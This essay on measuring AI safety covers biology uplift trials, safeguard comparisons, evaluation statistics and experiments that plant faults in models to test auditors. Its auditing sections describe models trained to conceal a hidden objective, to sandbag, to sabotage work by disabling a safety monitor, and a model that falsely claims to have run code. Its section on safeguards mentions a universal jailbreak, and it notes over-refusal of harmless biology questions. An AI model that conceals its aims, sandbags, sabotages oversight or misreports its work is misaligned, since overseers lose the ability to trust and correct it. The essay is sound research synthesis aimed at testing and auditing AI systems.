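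### A randomised trial in the laboratory

The biological safeguard matters only if the model would otherwise give meaningful help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received goals and equipment, but no instructions.

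The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured what the models add and did not test a safeguard. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who graded their samples did not, because two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before grading. The team registered its protocol before the work began and its statistical plan before anyone learned who was in which group.

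Asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus would be unethical, so they worked with a harmless one. They also did the work as separate tasks, some of them simplified, and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. These choices made the trial safe to run, but its results are weaker evidence of what would happen in a real attempt.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

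| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Main outcome, fixed in advance |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) | Secondary outcome |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) | Secondary outcome, smaller group |
| A "typical" task, all data pooled | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Chosen after the results |

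On the main outcome, the AI group did worse by only one person. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. By Hong and colleagues' own calculation, a trial with so few successes has about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, such as a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

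The pooled estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data, including tasks completed by people who did not finish the whole sequence. Under its statistical model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little on a typical task, and a gain of more than 2.62 times is unlikely. But the researchers chose that model after seeing the results, and the estimate is for a single task, not for making a virus. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which is consistent with a modest benefit.

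The result for regular attenders looks like the clearest sign of uplift, because a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. It still warrants some caution, because it is one of many comparisons and attendance came after the random assignment. If AI affected who kept attending, the two groups of attenders may have differed in other ways, even though each had 64 people.

So the trial gives no good evidence that AI in mid-2025 made beginners dangerous, but it doesn't show that the models were safe either, because it could easily have missed a worrying effect and tested only beginners working alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

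The result shifted expert opinion. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. They also judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, but this link between laboratory results and outbreaks is informed opinion that no trial can test.

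### Newer models and unlike attackers

The participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available in the later weeks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models to see where the AI group had gone wrong. They looked at the DNA task, whose first step, choosing materials, could be done entirely at a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 of the 60 people who reached this step had chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so the obstacle seemed to be laboratory skill.

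But the notebooks showed that many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%. The rate would be 21% if all 56 had been ready to succeed. The models had often given bad advice at this step, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

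This is a strong reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but weaker evidence that a new trial would find a large effect. The 29 who chose correctly may have been the most careful people in the group, and more likely to succeed in the lab anyway. Even with correct advice, participants would still have to carry out the lab work.

New models will keep coming out before trials like this one can report their results. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, according to a METR post by one of its authors, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The author thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding skilled staff, since leading biology benchmarks cost a similar amount, an estimated $0.4 million to $2.9 million. He proposes running such trials about every six months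 and using them to check the quick tests that developers can repeat for each model.

That is sensible where a developer can tighten a safeguard after release. It fails for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them if a trial finds a problem six months later.

Volunteers also differ from attackers, and it is hard to say whether this makes the measured risk too high or too low. The participants could not study at home, ask a friend or continue after eight weeks. Many also used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. A determined attacker could spend longer and learn to ask better questions. But the volunteers had a stocked laboratory and hourly pay, and they did not need to hide their work. An attacker might have none of these advantages.

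### Trials on screen and by developers

Researchers can run trials faster if participants only have to write down answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17%, between three and four times as high, with AI from roughly the same period as the laboratory trial. The reported uplift of 4.16 times (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds.

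This trial was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, and a few found some of the test questions online. These flaws are unlikely to explain so large a gap, and they do not explain why the two trials' results differ so much. That difference probably comes from the tasks, since a written test mostly requires knowing the right answer and laboratory work requires much more.

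For one of the tasks, both groups received the key research paper, and the AI group lost its advantage, scoring 0.53 to the internet group's 0.58. This result is tentative because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it fits the idea that uplift depends on what resources are available to people without AI.

Elicitation was a problem here too, because the models often did better alone than the people using them. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse, but their design cannot support that conclusion. No group used the same models with the safeguards off, so they could not measure how much help the safeguards withheld.

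Developers seldom publish uplift trials of their own. Of seven companies that the Future of Life Institute examined in mid-2025, only Anthropic had a documented one, with 8 to 10 people per group, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic's later trials used more expert participants but were still small. For Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a full procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted errors of 18 kinds, any one of which would make the procedure fail:

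| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But they still made well over 1.8 errors, and Anthropic had decided that only a result below that number would be notable. That threshold is cautious, since a procedure with a single critical error would still fail. Results from groups this small are also imprecise. People using Opus 4.6 made more errors than people using its predecessor had, perhaps because the earlier group had four days instead of three, or by chance. Anthropic doesn't mention random assignment or blinded grading in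 its account of the trial.

In a second trial of the same model, ten biologists used it in a written exercise to plan a catastrophic attack. The graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that worked without AI, so the graders had to judge for themselves how much the model had contributed.

In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and found what looked like a larger effect. To address weak elicitation, it paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI. It gave them a defensive task, protecting crops against an engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every team had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists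 would have won without it. The time saved is also uncertain, because it relies on graders' estimates that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it.

### Switching the safeguard on and off

A trial with three groups would answer both questions about the biological safeguard at once. Let *A* be the success rate with the internet only, *B* the rate with the model unprotected, and *C* the rate with its safeguards on. The model's uplift is *B* − *A*, and the share of it that the safeguard removes is

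(*B* − *C*) / (*B* − *A*)

If the three rates were 6%, 18% and 8%, the model would add 12 percentage points and the safeguard would remove 10 of them, or 83%. The laboratory trial measured only *A* and *B*, and found no clear difference between them for a safeguard to reduce. The on-screen trial measured only *A* and *C*.

This comparison is much easier to run on the model alone. Testers give it the same tasks with and without safeguards and keep everything else the same. Anthropic's June 2026 releases come close to such an experiment. Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved users, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. When a question to Fable 5 triggers the safeguards, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

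The two forms scored about the same in areas where the safeguards did not activate. Where they did, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8. The safeguard therefore works roughly as designed in ordinary testing, but it removes only the new model's advantage over the old one. On one virology test, where experts average 0.22, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47. If every question on that test activated the safeguard, the score would drop only to about 0.47, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped it from answering.

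Comparisons like this one describe ordinary use, but attackers look for exceptions. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, its experts found a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that gets round the safeguards on many requests. It worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A safeguard can therefore remove nearly all the uplift for ordinary users but almost none for someone who has the jailbreak. This is why OpenAI's guidance calls for testing safeguards against the strongest credible attack.

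The same design can test a change in training by comparing the earlier and later models, instead of comparing safeguards off and on. Testers have to repeat each task, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and check that nothing else has changed. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the earlier Claude Opus 4.7's 0.82. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the scoring rewards, not to a loss of ability. That is plausible, but a company should be as ready to look for such explanations when a score moves in its favour.

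Changing only one factor is difficult in practice. Participants in Anthropic's June trials mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5 that would not refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected this version to have much the same dangerous abilities as the final model but did not compare the two directly. Such a shortcut saves weeks, but the results apply to the released model only if Anthropic's expectation is right.

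Testers can also change what the model believes is at stake. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 52% of those runs and in none of the comparison runs. It may therefore have answered correctly because it suspected a test.

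A safeguard can also block harmless questions, and measuring this drawback takes the same care. After Anthropic's September 2026 update to its biology safeguards, harmless elementary questions trigger them 85% less often, according to R&D World, but the company did not publish the actual rate or the make-up of the test. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. The figure also doesn't show whether the looser safeguards still catch as many dangerous requests.

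Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the September models again came in two forms. Some life-science organisations can now use the more permissive one, so a test of the public version does not cover their use.

### Preregistration and independent replication

Preregistration made the laboratory trial much easier to judge. Readers can see that the team had promised to report the completion rates and chose the pooled estimate later. They can also see that the researchers changed the threshold for success in producing the virus after the trial had ended, though before they knew who had used AI.

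Specialists had also written down their forecasts beforehand, so nobody could claim afterwards that the result had been obvious.

Developers generally give outsiders less evidence to judge by. Anthropic states a threshold for most of its biological tests, but a reader who first sees the threshold beside the result cannot tell whether Anthropic set it before seeing that result. Thresholds that stay the same from one system card to the next are better, since they were public before the newer model's results. With little extra effort, a company could also file its plan with an outside registry before it runs a trial, sealed if the details are dangerous.

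Unlike preregistration, independent replication would test whether the result depends on one laboratory, one set of volunteers or one team's way of running the tasks. Nobody has published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest so far is the reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the research institute RAND, who could do it because the original team had kept the participants' conversations and notebooks. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and METR's author says that adding another model is straightforward once the volunteers are in place. A repeat could therefore give one group a 2025 model and another a current one, if developers kept the older model available. Any difference would then come from the models rather than from a new set of volunteers.

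## Measuring how often auditors find faults planted on purpose

A controlled experiment can also test the auditors. Suppose outside auditors spend two weeks on the biological safeguard and report that they found no way round it. The safeguard may be sound, or the auditors may have missed a flaw. To judge which is more likely, readers need to know how often such auditors find a flaw when there is one. Researchers have begun to measure this by planting faults in AI models and asking auditors to look for them.

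### What a clean report is worth

An auditor's *sensitivity* is the share of real faults it finds. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound systems it wrongly flags. If 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault, an auditor with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 12 of the 20 faulty models and 8 of the 80 sound ones. That leaves 80 models with clean reports, 8 of which are faulty. A model with a clean report therefore still has a 10% chance of a serious fault, compared with 20% before the audit.

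An auditor with 95% sensitivity would miss just one of the 20 faulty models. Of the 73 models with a clean report, one would be faulty, or about 1.4%. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *q* is the chance of a fault before the audit, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after a clean report is

*q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
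|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 95% | 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 60% | 1% | 9% | 94% |

Higher sensitivity mostly makes clean reports more reassuring, and fewer false alarms mostly make alarms more credible. Judging an auditor takes both rates, because one who flags every model has a sensitivity of 100%. The 20% starting point is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure for AI models. For someone who starts at 50%, a clean report from the auditor with 60% sensitivity still leaves a 31% chance of a fault.

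### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. Developers often train a model using a *reward model*, a second program that scores answers roughly as people would. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit quirks in these scores, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes that did not call for it, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had planted.

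Three of the teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, gave the model unusual prompts, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

This suggests that access matters a lot, but with only one team in the restricted group, nobody can separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The training data may also have made the task too easy. Natural faults seldom come with a written description, but some of the documents more or less stated what was wrong with the model, as Marks (2025) concedes in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*.

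Conversation alone seems to be a weak way to find this fault. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment on an openly available model. Simple methods that used only prompts and replies failed to reveal the model's objective.

### Automated auditors

A human team can audit a model with a planted fault only once, because afterwards the team knows the answer. Teams also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to form many of them. AI agents can repeat the same audit hundreds of times from the same starting point. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents. One, an investigator, found the hidden objective from the March experiment in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Another uncovered 7 of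 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read the suspicious conversations it produced.

The third agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers had described to it, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. That task is much easier than a full audit, where most of the work is figuring out what to suspect. The 13% and 42% figures may also overstate the investigator's ability, because the researchers developed it on the same model they used to test it.

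Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into models in four different ways, and also trained the models not to confess. An agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent audited, and how | Audits that found the planted behaviour |
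|---|---|
| All models, by ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| All models, with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| The easiest group of models, averaged over the tools | 51.3% |
| The hardest group, averaged over the tools | 22.2% |

If an auditor with 35.5% sensitivity had a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean report from it would lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 15%. But AuditBench cannot be used to measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The scoring was also generous, since the agent could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any one was right. However, the agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor might find more.

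Detection rates differed widely between faults. The agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits by conversation alone. In one group of models, it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits, but two of the extra tools raised that to 15. A clean report can therefore be strong evidence against one fault and almost no evidence against another, so auditors should report their sensitivity separately for each kind of fault.

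Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only prompted it, which seems to conflict with the March experiment. The agent's poor use of its tools partly explains this. When the researchers gave it one tool without help in using it, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of its audits. In other cases it had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

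Models that deliberately underperform are harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors could not reliably identify them.

### Audits that include sound models

An experiment can measure false alarms only if some of the models it tests have no planted fault. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studied *fine-tuning*, the extra training that customers can give a developer's model with their own data. Someone can use it to remove a model's safeguards. An agent audited eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with harmless fine-tuning, 20 times each, and gave every model a risk score from 0 to 10. Raising the score needed for an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more harmful models.

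With its best set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one model in five were harmful, a model flagged by such an auditor would have about a 93% chance of being harmful, while one that passed would still have a 10% chance. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to block a model, but passing the audit would not be enough to trust one.

The 1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it represents a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. The same tools detected only 6.2% of the harmful cases at a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models, and repeating audits does not make those five representative of the thousands that customers create. The 56.2% detection rate was the highest of nine results, one for each set of tools, so some of it may be luck.

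Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by disabling a safety monitor they were supposed to repair, and mixed them with two sound versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits then reviewed the results and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

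The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but this disappeared when it averaged over thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. This is a good reason to keep people in the process and to give outside auditors the raw conversations as well as the summary.

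Five models are too few to estimate how often the audit catches saboteurs or wrongly flags sound models. An auditor who catches half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight, and one who wrongly flags half of all sound models would still clear both one time in four. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide. The result supports the claim that Anthropic's audit can catch careless sabotage, but it doesn't show how well the audit would do against a model that conceals its aims.

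### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Software engineers have planted bugs in programs since the 1970s to estimate how many natural ones remain. If testers find 6 of 10 planted bugs and 3 natural ones, they have presumably found 60% of the natural bugs too, so there were about 5 in total and about 2 remain. The estimate is right only if planted and natural bugs are equally hard to find. The main objection to planted faults in AI is that nobody knows whether they are as hard to find as natural ones.

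Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow extra training can leave recognisable traces inside a model, whereas a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more diffuse. They may also be harder to find, because researchers often train the model to deny the fault, while many natural faults have nothing hiding them. The way a fault gets into a model affects how often auditors find it, since AuditBench's detection rates ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% across groups of models with the same 14 behaviours.

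Attempts to plant a fault can also fail. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench against preregistered criteria, and only 7 clearly showed their planted behaviour. An auditor who reports nothing wrong with one of the other six may be right. AuditBench's main results come from larger models, in which its authors did confirm the behaviours, but any test that scores auditors on planted faults needs a check that the faults are present.

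Defenders of the method reply that a failure to find planted faults is informative even if the faults are artificial, because auditors who miss a planted fault should not assure the public that a model has none. This reply is convincing if planted faults are at least as easy to find as natural ones. It is weaker for a model that researchers have trained intensively to conceal its fault, since auditors could miss that fault and still catch most of what goes wrong in practice. Success is harder to interpret, because a high detection rate on easy planted faults only sets an upper limit on how well the auditor would do with natural ones.

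Marks proposes testing auditors on natural faults that users found after a model's release, such as the extreme flattery of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Kane and colleagues did something similar with an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes produces false claims that it has run code. Other researchers had found this behaviour through a very large search, but Kane and colleagues saw no sign of it with their ordinary test prompts. They then briefly trained a small part of the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, on the theory that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has it. This brief training produced 64% of the effect of full training, compared with 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the large search had not found.

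This is encouraging evidence that a method developed on planted faults can work on natural ones. But the auditors had to know which behaviour to test for, and the researchers did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Any collection of known natural faults is also biased towards those that people have found.

### The dispute over a single score

Marks argues that auditing researchers should all aim to build tools that raise an auditing agent's success rate at finding faults in a standard set of test models. Researchers tend to invent a separate test for each new method, so nobody can tell which methods are best or whether the field is improving. He admits that a good measure would need many more realistic test models than exist, and warns that without them researchers might develop tools that work only on planted faults.

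Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can score on the old scale. He thinks a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people, and would rather have young researchers try to understand models than try to raise a score somebody else designed. Marks agreed about bad measures but thinks this one could become good. He replied that real understanding should let people solve problems that nobody else can, as physicists did in 1945 when they built a bomb far more powerful for its weight than earlier bombs.

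Ngo is probably right that detection rates would be a poor guide for the research as a whole, because the most important faults may be ones that nobody yet knows how to plant. But people who rely on an audit need to know the auditor's detection rate to decide how far to trust a clean report. Auditors therefore have to measure that rate, which they can do without researchers organising their field around it.

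### Known samples, sent blind

Medical laboratories have a similar problem, because a patient cannot tell whether a negative result is correct. In *proficiency testing*, an outside organisation sends a laboratory samples whose contents the organisation already knows, then checks the laboratory's results. US rules require this for many medical tests, typically with five samples three times a year. Laboratories usually know which samples are tests and may take more care with them.

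In *Crisis in Drug Testing*, Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) reported sending disguised samples to 13 laboratories that tested urine for drug-treatment clinics. The share of cocaine-containing samples that a laboratory missed ranged from none to all. They concluded that laboratories were more careful with samples they knew to be tests. Forensic laboratories can run such checks on themselves. Between 2015 and 2018, the Houston Forensic Science Center secretly put 973 made-up samples into its ordinary casework. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

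AI audits have not yet been tested truly blind. In the experiments with planted faults, the human auditors did not know the answer, but they knew they were in an experiment. A truly blind test would put a doctored model into a routine audit. The auditors would have agreed to such tests in general but would not know when one was happening. For a closed model, only the developer could make the doctored version, so an independent body would have to choose the fault and keep the record. Otherwise, the developer could tip off a friendly auditor. Repeating an auditor's measurements, as researchers did with pollution auditors in India, needs no planted fault but can miss anything that both sets of auditors overlook.

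Planting faults now takes less work. Marks has estimated that the model for the March 2025 experiment took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, and that he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. A blind test of the people who check the biological safeguard could take even less work, because it needs no retraining. The developer could switch off the filter for one language in the version it gives the testers and see whether they notice. This would measure how often they find a missing filter, but not how often they would find a new way past a working one.

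## How precisely a safety property can be measured

Testers estimate auditors' detection rates, models' uplift and safeguards' refusal rates from a limited number of trials, so the results would differ a little if they ran the trials again. *Noise* is variation in a result that does not come from the property the test is meant to measure. Averaging over more trials removes much of it. *Bias* is an error that pushes every result in the same direction, so more trials do not reduce it.

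Suppose a tester sends 1,000 dangerous requests to the model with the biological safeguard, and it gives harmful answers to 20 of them. The measured rate is 2%, but that figure depends on more than the safeguard:

| Source of variation | Why the result changes | How testers reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Another 1,000 requests would include more or fewer hard ones | Use more questions, on more separate topics |
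| Randomness in the answers | The model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time | Collect several answers to each question |
| Wording | A vaguer or more polite version of a request may get through | Try several wordings of each request |
| Software around the model | Tools, time limits and memory affect what the model can do | Fix and publish the set-up, and check that extra resources don't change the score |
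| Grader | People and automated graders disagree about what is harmful | Use several graders and check them against careful human labels |
| Scoring rule | Partial answers, crashes and cheating can count in different ways | Choose the rule beforehand and report the result under other rules |

### Error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that testers could have asked. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one that results from this sampling. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p* in *n* independent questions, it is

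√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

If the measured rate is 2% over 1,000 requests, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests.

This formula is wrong when questions come in related groups. If the 1,000 requests are 50 requests in 20 versions each, and the model always treats the 20 versions alike, the tester has really made only 50 observations. The standard error is then 2 points, not 0.44. Miller's correction for such *clusters* is

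√[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)]

SE is the uncorrected standard error, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers all such pairs, in both orders. If scores within a cluster tend to rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the corrected error is larger than SE. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected error was three times the uncorrected one.

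Repeating each question makes the result more precise, up to a limit. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half. Repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, as an alternative to repeats unless people will use the model at that setting, because it changes the behaviour under test.

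Testers can also calculate beforehand how many trials a comparison needs. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. To tell a harmful-answer rate of 2% from one of 1%, with 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false positive, each system needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 trials

Distinguishing a harmful-answer rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% takes about 23,500 trials per system, so a test of a few hundred requests cannot show that a new safeguard has halved a rate that low.

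Both systems should face the same requests if possible, because a request that gets past one safeguard is more likely to get past the other. For such a *paired comparison*, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* · SE_A · SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, about 1,200 requests would be enough to tell 2% from 1%. The saving costs nothing, so a developer that compares two versions of a safeguard on different requests is wasting data.

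Miller's intervals rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised tests have too few questions for the theorem to apply. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

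The approximation is worst near zero, which is where developers hope their harmful-answer rates will be. If a model fails 2 of 100 trials, the standard interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, though a rate can't be negative. If it fails none, the interval has zero width, as if the model were certain never to fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927 and runs from 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 failures in 100. They agree with Miller about tests with thousands of questions, but their alternatives are just as easy to compute, so safety testers have little reason to use the standard formula for small tests.

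### What the error bars leave out

These error bars account for the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, but not for other sources of variation, which are often larger.

The number of answers a tester needs depends on the claim. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testers who collect one answer per prompt misclassify 7.6% of prompts, and recommends collecting at least three. Three answers can show whether a model usually refuses, but not whether it always does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to small open models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

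Some of that 74% may be grader error. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. Even so, a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time.

Wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues also had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to get round the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Choosing the worst of 25 deliberately selects an extreme case, but real users will use far more than 25 wordings. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* that testers cannot discover this uncertainty by repeating the same prompt.

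The software around the model matters most for agents, which take many steps and can fail at any of them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a set of programming tasks. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and it still varied at a temperature of zero. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the hardware set-up alone can move scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a test of agents' computer skills, has since reduced this noise by running its tasks with far more time and memory than they needed, then choosing limits that did not affect the scores.

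Faulty tasks can also shift every score in the same direction. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. A test with such defects is good enough for choosing the better of two agents, but much less suitable for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because that depends on the score itself.

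For ordinary safety questions, the software surrounding a model may matter less. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that it explained 0.5% of the variation in safety scores on average, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The effect could still be large for a particular model and set-up.

Graders may be the largest source of error in safety tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, using several AI models as graders. Differences involving the grader accounted for 73% of the variation in ratings, and differences between questions within a hazard category accounted for about 21%. When a test uses only one automated grader, a narrow error bar may therefore show only that the test measured that grader's ratings precisely.

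*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with 6,642 human labels of models' answers to attacks and found that the graders often did little better than chance. This result overstates how poorly the graders perform in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. The human labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. For the biological safeguard, useless advice and a working procedure would both count as harmful under that definition.

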